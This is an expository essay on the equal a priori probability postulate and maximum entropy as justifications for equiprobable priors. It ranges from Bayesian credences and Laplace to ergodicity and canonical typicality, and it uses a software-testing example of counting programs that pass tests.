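# Equal a priori probabilities and maximum entropy as grounds for equiprobable priors

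## Background: what it means to give every possibility the same probability

A computer program can pass every test its developers run and still contain a fault. The tests check a limited number of cases, and many different programs, some sound and some not, would give the right answers in those cases. One way to estimate the probability that a particular program is sound is to take all the programs that would pass, find the share that are sound, and use that share as the probability. Using the share this way is disputed because it treats every program that passes as equally probable.

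Physicists also give every possibility the same probability when they calculate the properties of a gas. They rely on the equal a priori probability postulate of statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large bodies by the motions of their parts. Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives, use the principle of maximum entropy, which leads to the same equal probabilities in the simplest cases. In *Software Entropy*, Fotinós and Cabral (2026) discuss both rules as possible grounds for treating the programs that pass a set of tests as equiprobable, or equally likely.

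### Credences and priors

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it, to use the figure from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. A physicist may have a credence of 0.5 that a particular molecule is in the left half of its container, and a tester may have a credence of 0.9 that tonight's release will run without crashing. A prior is the set of credences a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, such as the physicist's credences before reading the pressure gauge or the tester's before running the tests. Because a prior is relative to the evidence, the tester's credences after Monday's tests are the prior for Tuesday's.

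Most Bayesians update on evidence by conditionalization. They set their credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. This preserves the ratios among the remaining possibilities. If one program was twice as probable as another before a test, and both pass, it is still twice as probable afterwards.

A toy case shows how much can depend on the prior. A cinema needs a one-line program that returns "yes" for customers aged 18 or over and "no" for younger ones, with ages in whole numbers. Suppose the line must compare the age with either 17 or 18, using one of the four signs `<`, `<=`, `>` and `>=`. That makes eight possible programs. Two are correct, `age >= 18` and `age > 17`, which are equivalent for whole numbers. The cinema runs a single test, which checks that the program returns "yes" for a customer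 aged 30. One tester starts with an equiprobable prior. Another expects programmers to copy the wording of the requirement, so starts with a skewed prior.

| Program | Sound? | Equal prior | After the test | Skewed prior | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` | yes | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 8/15 |
| `age > 17` | yes | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4/15 |
| `age > 18` | no | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/15 |
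| `age >= 17` | no | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/15 |
| each of the four with `<` or `<=` | no | 1/8 | 0 | 1/64 | 0 |

After seeing the same result, the tester with the equal prior has a credence of 1/2 that the program is sound, and the other has a credence of 12/15, or 0.8. Only the tester with the equal prior could have found the answer just by counting that two of the four programs that pass are sound.

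### Microstates, macrostates and W

In statistical mechanics, a microstate is a complete description of a system. For a gas of n molecules, it consists of three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates for each molecule, or 6n numbers in total (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, 2023). A macrostate is a coarser description based on large-scale measurable properties, such as volume and temperature. Each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, but a macrostate usually includes a great many microstates. For example, swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules of the same gas would change the microstate but not the temperature.

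Fotinós and Cabral apply these terms to software. Their microstate is the exact source text of a program, and their macrostate is the set of tests that the text passes. The cinema example has eight microstates, four of which belong to the macrostate "returns 'yes' at age 30".

W is the number of microstates compatible with a macrostate. With the cinema's single test, W = 4. A second test, which requires the program to return "yes" at 18, excludes `age > 18` and reduces W to 3. A third, which requires "no" at 17, excludes `age >= 17` and reduces W to 2, and both remaining programs are correct. Tests of real programs don't narrow the candidates to a few correct ones. Fotinós and Cabral start from every string of characters up to a given length, discard the strings that break the grammar of the programming language, then discard those that fail a test, and W is the number left. A text of only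 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can take more than 10^197 forms.

For a physical example, take 100 molecules in a box and record only which half of the box each one is in. There is one arrangement with all 100 on the left, so that macrostate has W = 1. There are about 10^29 arrangements with exactly 50 on each side. If every arrangement is equally probable, the probability of a macrostate is its W divided by the total number of arrangements, which comes to about 8% for the even split and less than one in 10^30 for all 100 on the left. Equal probabilities for microstates therefore produce very unequal ones for macrostates, and that is where the assumption gets its predictive power. (In a full treatment positions and momenta vary continuously, so physicists measure the volume of a region of possible states where this example counts arrangements.)

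### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the states. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For the cinema's equal prior, each of the eight programs contributes 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 3/8, and the total is 3 bits. The number has a plain meaning: three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one program out of eight.

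The skewed prior covers the same eight programs, but its entropy is lower:

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/16 × 4) + 4 × (1/64 × 6) = 2 bits.

Someone who held that prior and first asked whether the program was `age >= 18` would expect to finish after one question half the time. If they chose later questions well, they would need two questions on average. The eight probabilities come from a horse race in Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory*, which the forum thread *help understanding shannon entropy* quotes.

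The entropy of a distribution is zero when one state has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum only when all the states are equally probable. For W states the maximum is log W, which is 3 bits for eight states. Physicists multiply this logarithm by Boltzmann's constant, k, which sets the units, and write S = k log W.

The gap between H and log W matters for software. Fotinós and Cabral want to know the entropy of the programs that programmers actually write under a given set of tests. Nobody has the probabilities needed to calculate it, so they use log W as an upper limit. In the cinema's case, the limit after one test is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while the skewed credences in the table have an entropy of about 1.64 bits.

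### Laplace and the principle of indifference

Conditionalization is a rule for revising a prior. It does not determine which prior to start from, and Bayesians disagree about whether anything else does. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also require a prior to be free from bias, which they take to mean at least that it should assign equal credence to certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

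The best-known early statement of that idea is in the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, quoted here from the 1902 English translation). Laplace wrote that the theory of chance reduces events to a number of "equally possible" cases, meaning cases that "we may be equally undecided about". The probability of an event is then the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. A century later the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its present name, the principle of indifference, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) he "was no friend of the principle". In the principle's usual form, possibilities get equal credence when no evidence favours one over another.

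Evidence can fail to favour one possibility over another in two ways. There may be no evidence, as when a tester who has never seen code has to guess whether the cinema's programmer wrote `>` or `>=`. Or the evidence may balance out, as when the tester knows that one of the cinema's two programmers always writes `>` and the other always writes `>=`, but not which of them wrote the code.

Laplace held that cases can simply be counted only when they are equally possible. To find the probability of at least one head in two throws of a coin, he listed four equally possible cases (two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, two tails) and answered 3/4, since three of them contain a head. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert had reasoned that a head on the first throw makes a second unnecessary, which leaves three cases: heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice. Counting these as equally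 possible gives 2/3. Laplace replied that heads at once merges two of the original four cases, so it has a probability of 1/2 and the others have 1/4 each. The answer is then 1/2 + 1/4, which is again 3/4. When cases are not equally possible, one has to work out the possibility of each, which Laplace called "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

The same essay describes the relation between microstates and macrostates in different terms. Laplace held that a hundred heads in a row is no less possible than any particular jumbled sequence, even though people find it extraordinary. Regular sequences turn up more rarely "only because they are less numerous". The arithmetic is the same as for the 100 molecules in their box.

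### A claim about a process and a claim about belief

Calling a set of states equally probable can describe either the physical system or the state of mind of someone observing it. Laplace's coin is "large and very thin", with two faces that are "perfectly similar". These are properties of the coin, while being equally undecided between heads and tails is a condition of the person watching it. Either can easily be present without the other.

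As a claim about a process, equal probability means that the process produces each state equally often or, for a system such as a gas that moves from state to state, that the system visits each one equally often in the long run. As a claim about belief, it means that nothing a person knows favours any of the states. One claim can be true when the other is false. If a coin is visibly bent but an observer cannot tell which way the bend will tip it, indifference gives heads a credence of 1/2 on the first throw, although everyone agrees that the coin does not produce heads and tails equally often. If a fair coin has already landed and an observer has seen the upper face, the observer should not give heads and tails equal credence, even though the process produces them equally often.

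Philosophers often distinguish more than two kinds of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main concepts: the degree to which evidence supports a statement, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical feature of things such as radium atoms, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. This report groups the first two under belief and the third under the process. Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, keeps to two kinds and warns against conflating them.

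Observation can test a claim about a process. If a coin keeps landing heads more often than tails, Laplace says, we come to believe in "a secret cause" in its constitution that favours heads. Myrvold says, more carefully, that frequencies in a long series of independent trials are evidence about the chances but are not the chances themselves. The cinema could run such a test by asking 400 programmers to write the age check separately and keeping the programs that pass at age 30. If the process produced the four passing programs equally often, each would make up about a quarter of those kept. If nine out of ten read `age >= 18`, that would refute the claim. For a gas, the test has to be indirect because nobody can record the position and momentum of every molecule.

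No such count could refute a claim about belief. If a tester gave each passing program a credence of 1/4 before seeing the collection, the count does not show that the tester reasoned badly. The count is new evidence, and once the tester has it, the principle of indifference no longer applies. The principle is a norm for what credences a person ought to have in a given state of knowledge. People argue for or against such norms by asking whether they are consistent, whether they lead to good decisions, and whether another norm does better.

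Even in physics, it is not obvious whether probabilities are credences or properties of the system being studied. Myrvold observes that statistical mechanics textbooks typically begin by noting how little anyone knows about the state of a gas beyond a few measured quantities, which suggests that the probabilities are credences. But the theory is supposed to recover objective laws about heat, which suggests that they are properties of the gas. Myrvold thinks statistical mechanics needs a concept that combines the two.

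Much of the dispute over equiprobable priors is about whether an argument needs only an expected value or also confidence that the actual result will be close to it. Suppose the cinema belongs to a chain that buys 1,000 age-check programs from different suppliers, all of which pass at age 30, and wants to know how many are faulty. A tester with a credence of 1/2 in the soundness of each program should expect 500 faulty ones on average, but this doesn't justify confidence that the number will be close to 500. For all the tester knows, every supplier copied the same line from the same manual, and the number is 0 or 1,000. The tester would have to know something about how the suppliers write programs to forecast a figure near 500 with any confidence.

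## What the equal a priori probability postulate says

The postulate is that an isolated system in equilibrium is equally likely to be in any microstate accessible to it. A system is in equilibrium when its large-scale properties have stopped changing. For a gas in a sealed and insulated flask, an accessible microstate must at least have the right number of molecules, all inside the flask, and the right total energy. The probabilities are called "a priori" because physicists assume them at the start of a calculation rather than derive them from the laws of motion. Facchi and Garnero (2017), in *Quantum Thermodynamics and Canonical Typicality*, call the postulate's validity one of the most controversial issues in the foundations of the subject, since nobody can prove it.

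### The classical and quantum versions

Phase space is an imaginary space with one axis for each of the 6n numbers in a gas's microstate. Each point represents one microstate, and as the molecules move, the point representing the gas traces a path. A simple example is a weight bouncing on a spring. Its phase space is a flat sheet with position along one axis and momentum along the other, and its path is an ellipse, which is larger if the weight has more energy. If we know only that the energy lies between E and E + δ, the possible states fill a thin elliptical band. For a gas, the corresponding region is called the energy shell.

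In the classical version of the postulate, the probability that the system is in some part of the shell is the volume of that part divided by the volume of the whole shell. The probability density is therefore

ρ = 1/Γ inside the shell, and 0 outside it,

where Γ is the shell's volume. Physicists call this the microcanonical distribution. It gives equal probability to equal volumes, which is different from giving it to equal areas of the shell's surface, because the shell is thicker in some places than in others.

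In quantum mechanics, a system in a finite container has separate energy states that one can count. If d of them lie between E and E + δ, the postulate assigns each a probability of 1/d. The band must be narrow by everyday standards but wide enough to hold many states, since a band narrower than the gap between neighbouring levels might contain none. Quantum states can also combine and interfere with one another like waves, so physicists make a second assumption, that the phases of these waves are random and the interference therefore averages out. Facchi and Garnero attribute the randomness to unavoidable interactions with the environment, which is slightly at odds with the assumption that the system is isolated.

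### Liouville's theorem

The classical version compares regions of phase space by their volume in positions and momenta, partly because of Liouville's theorem. By this theorem, if all the states in a region develop according to the laws of mechanics, the region moves and may change shape, but its volume stays the same.

For the easy case of a weight on a spring, *Evolution of Phase Space Probabilities* describes a collection of identical oscillators with different amplitudes. They all take the same time to complete a cycle, so the whole distribution rotates and returns to where it began.

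Falling stones show why the choice of axes matters. Suppose the stones' heights and momenta at first fill a small rectangle on a graph. The faster stones get ahead of the slower ones, so the rectangle becomes a parallelogram with the same area. On a graph of height against kinetic energy, the area would grow, doubling by the time the stones' speed had doubled. A distribution that was uniform on that graph would not stay uniform.

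Probability in phase space thus behaves like an incompressible fluid. If it fills the energy shell evenly, as much flows into each region as flows out, and the distribution stays even. A description of equilibrium requires this, because the probabilities should not change while the gas sits in its flask.

But other distributions also stay constant. Boltzmann gave the example of molecules lined up between two parallel walls so that they collide only head-on. They could bounce back and forth forever without visiting most of the energy shell. The theorem also doesn't make an uneven distribution even. If one region starts with twice the probability density of another, the motion carries both densities along unchanged. The 2010 lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* describe the postulate only as "in harmony with" Liouville's theorem. Singling out the uniform distribution requires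 a further assumption about the motion, such as ergodicity.

### Deriving S = k log W

The Gibbs entropy formula is the entropy H multiplied by Boltzmann's constant:

S = −k Σ p log p,

with natural logarithms. Under the postulate, each of the W accessible microstates has p = 1/W. Since log(1/W) = −log W, each state contributes (k/W) log W to the sum. There are W such contributions, so

S = W × (k/W) log W = k log W.

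According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), this formula is engraved on Boltzmann's tombstone, although he never wrote it down.

The logarithm makes the entropies of separate bodies add up. If one flask has W₁ microstates and another has W₂, the pair has W₁ × W₂, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The formula also gives numbers that physicists can compare with measurements of heat. When a thin gas expands into twice its original volume without losing energy, each molecule has twice as many places to be, so W grows by a factor of 2ⁿ and the entropy rises by nk log 2. Thermodynamics, which makes no mention of molecules, gives the same increase. (For a classical gas, W is the volume of the shell divided by the volume of a small standard cell. Changing the size of the cell adds a constant to every entropy and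 leaves the differences alone.)

### Three oscillators sharing three units of energy

Consider three quantum oscillators, A, B and C, each of which can hold a whole number of units of energy. They are isolated and have three units between them. One oscillator may hold all three units, which can happen in three ways. The units may be split 2, 1 and 0, in six ways. Or each oscillator may hold one. That makes ten microstates, and the postulate gives each a probability of 1/10. (The count depends on how many units each oscillator has, without regard to which units they are.)

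The probabilities for A alone follow by counting what B and C can do with the remaining energy.

| Units held by A | Units left for B and C | Ways B and C can share them | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4/10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3/10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/10 |

A is four times as likely to have none of the energy as to have all of it, because the other two have more ways to share three units than to share none. Assuming equal probabilities for the whole system has produced unequal ones for a part of it, so it matters which system the postulate is applied to. Applying it to A alone would give each row 1/4, which makes A's average energy 1.5 units. Doing the same for B and C would bring the average total to 4.5 units, but the three oscillators have only three.

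With more oscillators, the pattern becomes simpler. If 1,000 of them share 1,000 units, a given oscillator holds 0, 1, 2 or 3 units with probabilities very close to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Each extra unit roughly halves the probability. If the same oscillators shared 9,000 units, each extra unit would multiply the probability by about 9/10, so high energies would be less rare. Probabilities that fall by a constant ratio with each extra unit of energy form a Boltzmann distribution, and the ratio depends on the temperature.

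The general argument has the same form. Suppose a small part of an isolated system is in a particular state with energy ε. The rest then has energy E − ε, and the probability of the small part's state is proportional to the number of microstates, W_rest(E − ε), open to the rest. If ε is small compared with E, the logarithm of that number falls almost in a straight line:

log W_rest(E − ε) ≈ log W_rest(E) − βε.

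Here β is the rate at which log W_rest rises with energy, and it equals 1/kT, where T is the temperature. Undoing the logarithm gives a probability proportional to e^(−ε/kT). Facchi and Garnero's version of this derivation requires the rest to be much larger than the part and to interact with it only weakly, so that their energies can be added.

### From Boltzmann to Tolman

Ludwig Boltzmann arrived at the microcanonical distribution in 1868. According to Gallavotti's *Ergodicity* (2016), he took the probability of a region of phase space to be proportional to the fraction of time the system spends there. His derivation assumed, without saying so, that a single path visits the whole energy surface. Boltzmann stated this assumption in an 1871 paper, where he also questioned whether it was correct.

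The physicist James Clerk Maxwell preferred a different definition. In an 1879 passage that *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021) quotes, he imagines a great many similar systems with the same total energy but different starting positions and momenta, and counts how many are in a given state at one moment. Boltzmann had already used this method in 1871. In 1877, Boltzmann divided phase space into small cells and identified equilibrium with the macrostate that the largest number of arrangements would produce. The distribution of 1868 thus acquired several interpretations within about a decade, and a physicist could use it without deciding whether its probabilities referred to time, imaginary copies or arrangements.

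The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs built a general theory on Maxwell's kind of collection, now called an ensemble. His *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics* (1902) centers on what he called the canonical distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially as its energy rises. The microcanonical distribution comes only in the tenth chapter. Gibbs later showed that a very small part of a large microcanonical system can be treated as canonical, which is the step from ten equal microstates to A's unequal probabilities, but for a much larger system. In the preface, he disclaims any attempt to explain "the mysteries of nature" and presents the work as a branch of mathematics. That left open why a real flask of gas should follow one distribution and not another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gibbs did not discuss the choice systematically.

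According to Phillies (2017), in *Readings and Misreadings of J. Willard Gibbs' Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics*, later physicists often learned Gibbs's theory secondhand. One source was a 1912 encyclopedia article by Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, who put equal probabilities first and said the canonical distribution seemed like "an analytical trick". Another was *The Principles of Statistical Mechanics* (1938) by the American physicist Richard Tolman, which introduces the "hypothesis of equal a priori probabilities" in section 23. The Ehrenfests and Tolman both reconciled equal probabilities with the canonical distribution by arguing that nearly all the systems in a canonical ensemble have almost the same energy.

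Phillies objects that this is often true but not always, and that Gibbs knew it. A glass of ice water is an exception, because extra energy melts some of the ice without warming the mixture, so systems at the same temperature can have very different energies. Here the canonical distribution can't be treated as equivalent to equal probabilities. It can still be derived from the postulate, but only by applying it to the glass and its surroundings together.

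### The conditions for using it

Isolation keeps a system's energy fixed, but it does not by itself make the microstates equally probable. If someone fills a thousand perfectly insulated flasks from the same warm bath and seals them, each flask is isolated, but their energies differ slightly, and an individual microstate is less probable the higher its energy. Phillies points out that every system in Gibbs's canonical ensemble is isolated in this way. The postulate applies only when the flasks considered have energies within the same narrow range.

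Several textbooks leave this restriction out, and Phillies finds that Tolman's general statement does too. The omission would have large effects if anyone took these statements literally. Suppose all we know about the 1,000 oscillators is that they share at most 1,000 units. The number of microstates grows so fast with energy that 99.9% of them have 991 units or more. If we treated them all as equally probable, we would be almost certain that the energy was close to the maximum, even though we knew only the maximum.

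The system must also be in equilibrium. Suppose a gas fills the left half of a flask and someone removes the partition holding it there. Microstates with the gas spread through the whole flask become accessible at once, but for an instant the gas is still on the left. Equal probabilities would make that arrangement almost impossible, as with the 100 molecules in their box. The postulate applies once the gas has spread out, and it doesn't explain why the gas spreads or how long this takes.

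The third requirement is a correct list of accessible microstates, which energy alone does not determine. Cold hydrogen and oxygen mixed in a flask have the same energy as a certain quantity of very hot steam, but the steam has far more microstates. A physicist who counted all these microstates would predict that the flask contained steam. Without a spark, however, the reaction is so slow that the mixture can last for years, so for most purposes the steam microstates must be excluded.

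Physicists sometimes don't know enough to list the states a system can reach. In 1902 the theory gave a two-atom molecule six independent ways to move: three directions of travel and three axes of rotation. Gibbs noted in the preface that heat measurements were consistent with only five. Quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy. Rotation about the line joining the two atoms has energy levels so far apart that ordinary collisions almost never excite it, so the classical count had included states that were effectively out of reach.

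### Knowledge or hypothesis?

Tolman's case for the postulate mixes a claim about belief with a claim about physical systems. He makes probabilities proportional to volume in phase space provided that "our actual knowledge of the system is equally well represented" by each of the regions in question. If we know only that the energy lies in a certain range, Tolman thinks we have no justification for favouring one part of the phase space in that range over another part of equal volume. This is the principle of indifference, with volume used to decide which possibilities count as equal. Tolman calls the postulate the only one available "without proceeding in an arbitrary manner". Phillies considers this inconsistent with Tolman's having introduced Gibbs's canonical distribution a few pages earlier.

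Yet Tolman also calls the postulate a hypothesis, whose ultimate justification is that its consequences agree with the observed behaviour of real systems. Ignorance of where the molecules are can't guarantee that agreement, because a pressure predicted from equal probabilities could differ from the measured pressure.

More recent works tend to emphasise one half of this or the other. *Probabilistic Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2015) treats the postulate purely as a way of reasoning under uncertainty and concludes that it "requires no justification from physics". *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) instead justifies it by the success of statistical mechanics in explaining the thermal properties of many different systems.

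If the postulate is only a rule for reasoning from limited knowledge, the wrong prediction for two-atom molecules need not count against it, since a physicist in 1902 could have followed the rule correctly and still been wrong about the heat capacity. If it is a hypothesis about gases, the wrong prediction is evidence that either the hypothesis or another assumption used with it is false. Physicists kept the postulate but changed the list of microstates, and the revised theory gave the right heat capacities.

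## Why physicists accept the postulate

*The Geometric Foundations of Microcanonical Thermodynamics* (2025) describes the weighting of states as an external structure that physicists add to the laws of motion. They have defended this addition by appealing to how a system moves through its microstates over time, to properties that almost all microstates share, to the observer's ignorance, and to the success of the resulting predictions.

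### Ergodicity

Boltzmann's 1868 derivation, which treated probabilities as shares of time, relied on the ergodic hypothesis. Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024), in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, state it as the assumption that a gas's path eventually passes through every small cell of the energy surface and spends the same amount of time in each. In the modern definition, a system is ergodic if, in the long run,

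(time spent in region A) / (total time) = (volume of A) / (volume of the whole accessible space)

for every region A and almost every starting point. If a region fills a third of the space, an ergodic system spends a third of its time there.

In the 1930s, the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that the left-hand side settles to a definite value for almost every starting point. He also proved that this value is the same for almost every starting point if and only if, however the accessible space is divided into two parts with nonzero volume, some path crosses from one part to the other.

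A weight on a single spring meets Birkhoff's condition, because its possible states at a given energy form one ellipse and it passes through all of them. Two weights on separate springs don't meet the condition, because each keeps its own energy forever, so states in which the first weight has most of the energy never lead to states in which the second does. The weights still fail the condition when a third spring connects them if every spring pulls in proportion to its stretch, because the energy in each of two joint patterns of vibration then stays constant.

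If a gas is ergodic, a physicist can use the postulate without following each molecule. A pressure gauge responds slowly compared with molecular collisions, so its reading is close to an average over time, which the physicist can calculate from volumes in phase space. The physicist takes the share of time the gas spends in a region of phase space as the probability of finding it there. This assumes that the moment of observation is unrelated to the state of the gas. Someone who always looks just after removing a partition that held the gas on the left will find it on the left every time, even if it rarely returns there.

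Physicists successfully apply statistical mechanics to many systems that are not ergodic. The atoms of a solid vibrate around fixed positions, so the solid visits only a small part of its energy surface. In an ideal gas the molecules never collide, so each keeps its speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 1996 paper by the philosophers John Earman and Miklós Rédei, concludes that ergodicity can't explain the approach to equilibrium in all systems. Nobody knows whether most other systems are ergodic. Baldovin and colleagues call Birkhoff's condition "almost useless" for statistical mechanics, because it is generally impossible to decide whether a given system meets it.

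A computer experiment of 1955 gave physicists more reason for doubt. Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam, with Mary Tsingou as programmer, simulated chains of 16, 32 and 64 masses joined by springs whose pull was not quite proportional to their stretch. They put all the energy into the slowest pattern of vibration and expected it to spread evenly over the others. Instead, a few patterns exchanged energy, and then almost all of it returned to the first. A theorem that Andrei Kolmogorov outlined in 1954 and Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser later completed suggests why. If a system moves in a perfectly regular way, a small enough disturbance leaves most of its regular paths nearly intact.

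Even an ergodic system can take far too long to visit all its microstates. There are about 10^30 ways to assign 100 molecules to the two halves of a box. At one new arrangement every billionth of a second, the gas would need about 3,000 times the age of the universe to go through them all. No measurement lasts long enough for the gas to spend equal time in each microstate. If a gauge still shows the calculated pressure within a second, that must be because nearly every microstate gives about the same pressure, so a tiny sample is enough. The mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin built a defence of statistical mechanics on this fact, which depends more on the number of molecules than on the details of their motion.

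The argument from ergodicity also has a logical gap. The definition of ergodicity allows exceptional starting points, even infinitely many, as long as their total volume is zero. Zero volume makes them improbable only if probability goes with volume, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. David Malament and Sandy Zabell proposed a solution in 1980. According to Werndl's *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013), they argued that experimenters have too little control over a gas to produce a distribution in which shifting a region slightly makes its probability jump. They proved that any distribution without such jumps gives zero probability to every region of zero volume. Together with ergodicity, this yields the postulate, because equilibrium requires a distribution that doesn't change over time, and in an ergodic system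 the uniform distribution is the only unchanging one without jumps.

Critics replied that the microstate an experimenter produces depends on what the molecules were doing beforehand as well as on the apparatus settings, so imprecise control over the settings doesn't guarantee a smooth distribution over microstates. Werndl thinks this objection applies to a later reconstruction of the argument, not to the argument Malament and Zabell intended.

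Peter Vranas suggested in 1998 that a system need only be epsilon-ergodic, meaning ergodic on all of its accessible space except a part that takes up a tiny fraction, ε, of the volume. Because that part can have some volume, Vranas needs the stronger assumption that regions of tiny volume have tiny probability. Frigg's *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) reports that Vranas defended the assumption by appealing to the limited precision of measurements, but admitted that the defence used premises he could not justify.

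Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, apply the idea to gases. They argue that Kolmogorov's theorem is no obstacle, because it covers only very small disturbances of regular motion and gases don't meet its conditions. They also cite mathematical and numerical evidence that gases are epsilon-ergodic. If so, a gas that starts in one half of a flask will almost certainly spread out, provided the exceptional microstates make up a tiny share of the macrostate it starts in. A small ε doesn't guarantee this, because with all 100 molecules on the left, the starting macrostate is less than 10^-30 of the whole space, and exceptional microstates could fill it. Frigg and Werndl limit their claim to gases and note that an epsilon-ergodic system may approach equilibrium quickly or slowly.

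### Typicality

Boltzmann's 1877 counting method seems to avoid these problems because it compares numbers of arrangements without following any path. But according to *Nonequilibrium and Irreversibility* (2025), the method still relies on the tacit assumption that the motion reaches every microstate compatible with the energy and volume, and it doesn't prove that equilibrium follows the microcanonical distribution.

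Physicists who argue from typicality make a weaker claim than the postulate. They hold that almost all microstates, measured by volume, have the properties of equilibrium, so we should expect a gas to have those properties unless something singles it out as an exception. Boltzmann answered his critic Ernst Zermelo with this argument, writing that "by far the largest number of possible states are 'Maxwellian'", meaning that their molecules have the spread of speeds Maxwell calculated for equilibrium.

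The proportions become extreme as the number of molecules grows. With 100 molecules, about 96% of the arrangements have between 40 and 60 in the left half of the box. With 10,000, fewer than one arrangement in 10^80 falls outside the range from 4,000 to 6,000. The prediction that the molecules will be spread almost evenly can therefore hold even if the arrangements are far from equally probable. If some process made the exceptional arrangements a million times more probable, their total probability would still be below one in 10^74. A change of that size could overturn a prediction based on a property that holds for half of the microstates, or even for 99% of them. Not all physical systems have such extreme proportions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some of them the non-equilibrium macrostates together take up more of the space than the equilibrium one.

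Quantum physicists have turned the idea into a theorem, known as canonical typicality. A wave function is a complete quantum description of a system. If two systems are entangled, the pair has a wave function but neither member has one of its own, and the fullest possible description of either member is a mixture of states with various probabilities. Popescu, Short and Winter, in *The foundations of statistical mechanics from entanglement*, consider a small system and a much larger environment that together have a single wave function. The wave function must satisfy some constraint, such as a total energy within a narrow band. They compare two descriptions of the small system. One, ρ, follows from the actual wave function of the whole. The other, Ω, would follow if every allowed state of the whole were equally probable. They prove that the share of wave functions for which

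distance(ρ, Ω) ≥ ε + √(d_S/d_E)

is at most 2 exp(−d_R ε²/18π³). Here d_S is the number of independent states of the small system, d_E is the effective number for the environment, d_R is the number the constraint allows for the whole, and ε is any positive number. The distance runs from 0, when no measurement could tell the two descriptions apart, to 2, when a single measurement always could.

Suppose the small system is one magnetic atom with two states, its environment is 40 more atoms of the same kind, and there is no constraint. Then d_S = 2, d_E = 2^40 and d_R = 2^41. By the theorem, fewer than one wave function in 10^16 gives a distance of 0.0001 or more.

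In *Canonical Typicality* (2005), Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues reached a similar result for a system in weak contact with a large heat bath. For the overwhelming majority of wave functions in a narrow energy band, the system follows the Boltzmann distribution. They found parts of the argument in a 1952 appendix by Erwin Schrödinger.

These results replace the postulate in the derivation of the Boltzmann distribution. Popescu and colleagues use a "Principle of Apparently Equal a priori Probability" instead, according to which, for almost every state of the whole system, a small part is nearly indistinguishable from what it would be if all the states were equally probable. The whole system can be in a single, fully known state, so the principle doesn't depend on ignorance. They add that their result describes what most states are like and doesn't show that a system in an unusual state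 will leave it.

"Almost every" still depends on a measure. Goldstein and colleagues explicitly use the uniform measure over the wave functions in the energy band. *Canonical Typicality For Other Ensembles Than Micro-Canonical* (2023) proves similar theorems for a wide range of other measures, and under each one, the typical description of the small system is the one that corresponds to that measure. The theorems therefore derive the small system's description from a measure chosen for the whole system, but physicists need some other reason for choosing that measure.

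The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky tried to justify the uniform measure by counting. He gave equal weight to each of the 2^n strings of n zeros and ones. He then let n grow without limit and read each endless string as a binary fraction, which gave him the uniform measure on the numbers between 0 and 1. Werndl objects that other ways of turning strings into numbers lead to other measures, and that Pitowsky ignored how the system changes over time. Suppose a system's state is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step to 4x(1 − x). If we spread many such systems evenly, 10% of them start below 0.1, but only about 5% are there after one step. The standard measure for this system, which stays the same from step to step, puts about 20% of them below 0.1.

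Werndl proposes that a measure of typicality should stay constant under the motion and should give zero to the same regions that have zero probability under realistic ways of preparing a system. The usual measure of statistical mechanics meets these conditions, and Werndl proves that any other measure that meets them makes the same properties typical, in the strict sense that a typical property holds everywhere except on a region of zero volume. This result is weaker than the postulate, because if no path crosses between two halves of the energy shell, a measure that gave one half twice the density of the other would also meet the conditions.

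Frigg and Werndl object to any explanation of the behaviour of gases that appeals to typicality but leaves out motion. How a macrostate changes depends on how the underlying microstate moves, and some systems, such as a set of separate oscillators, never approach equilibrium. Other philosophers, including Dustin Lazarovici and Paula Reichert, deny that the argument needs an extra assumption about motion.

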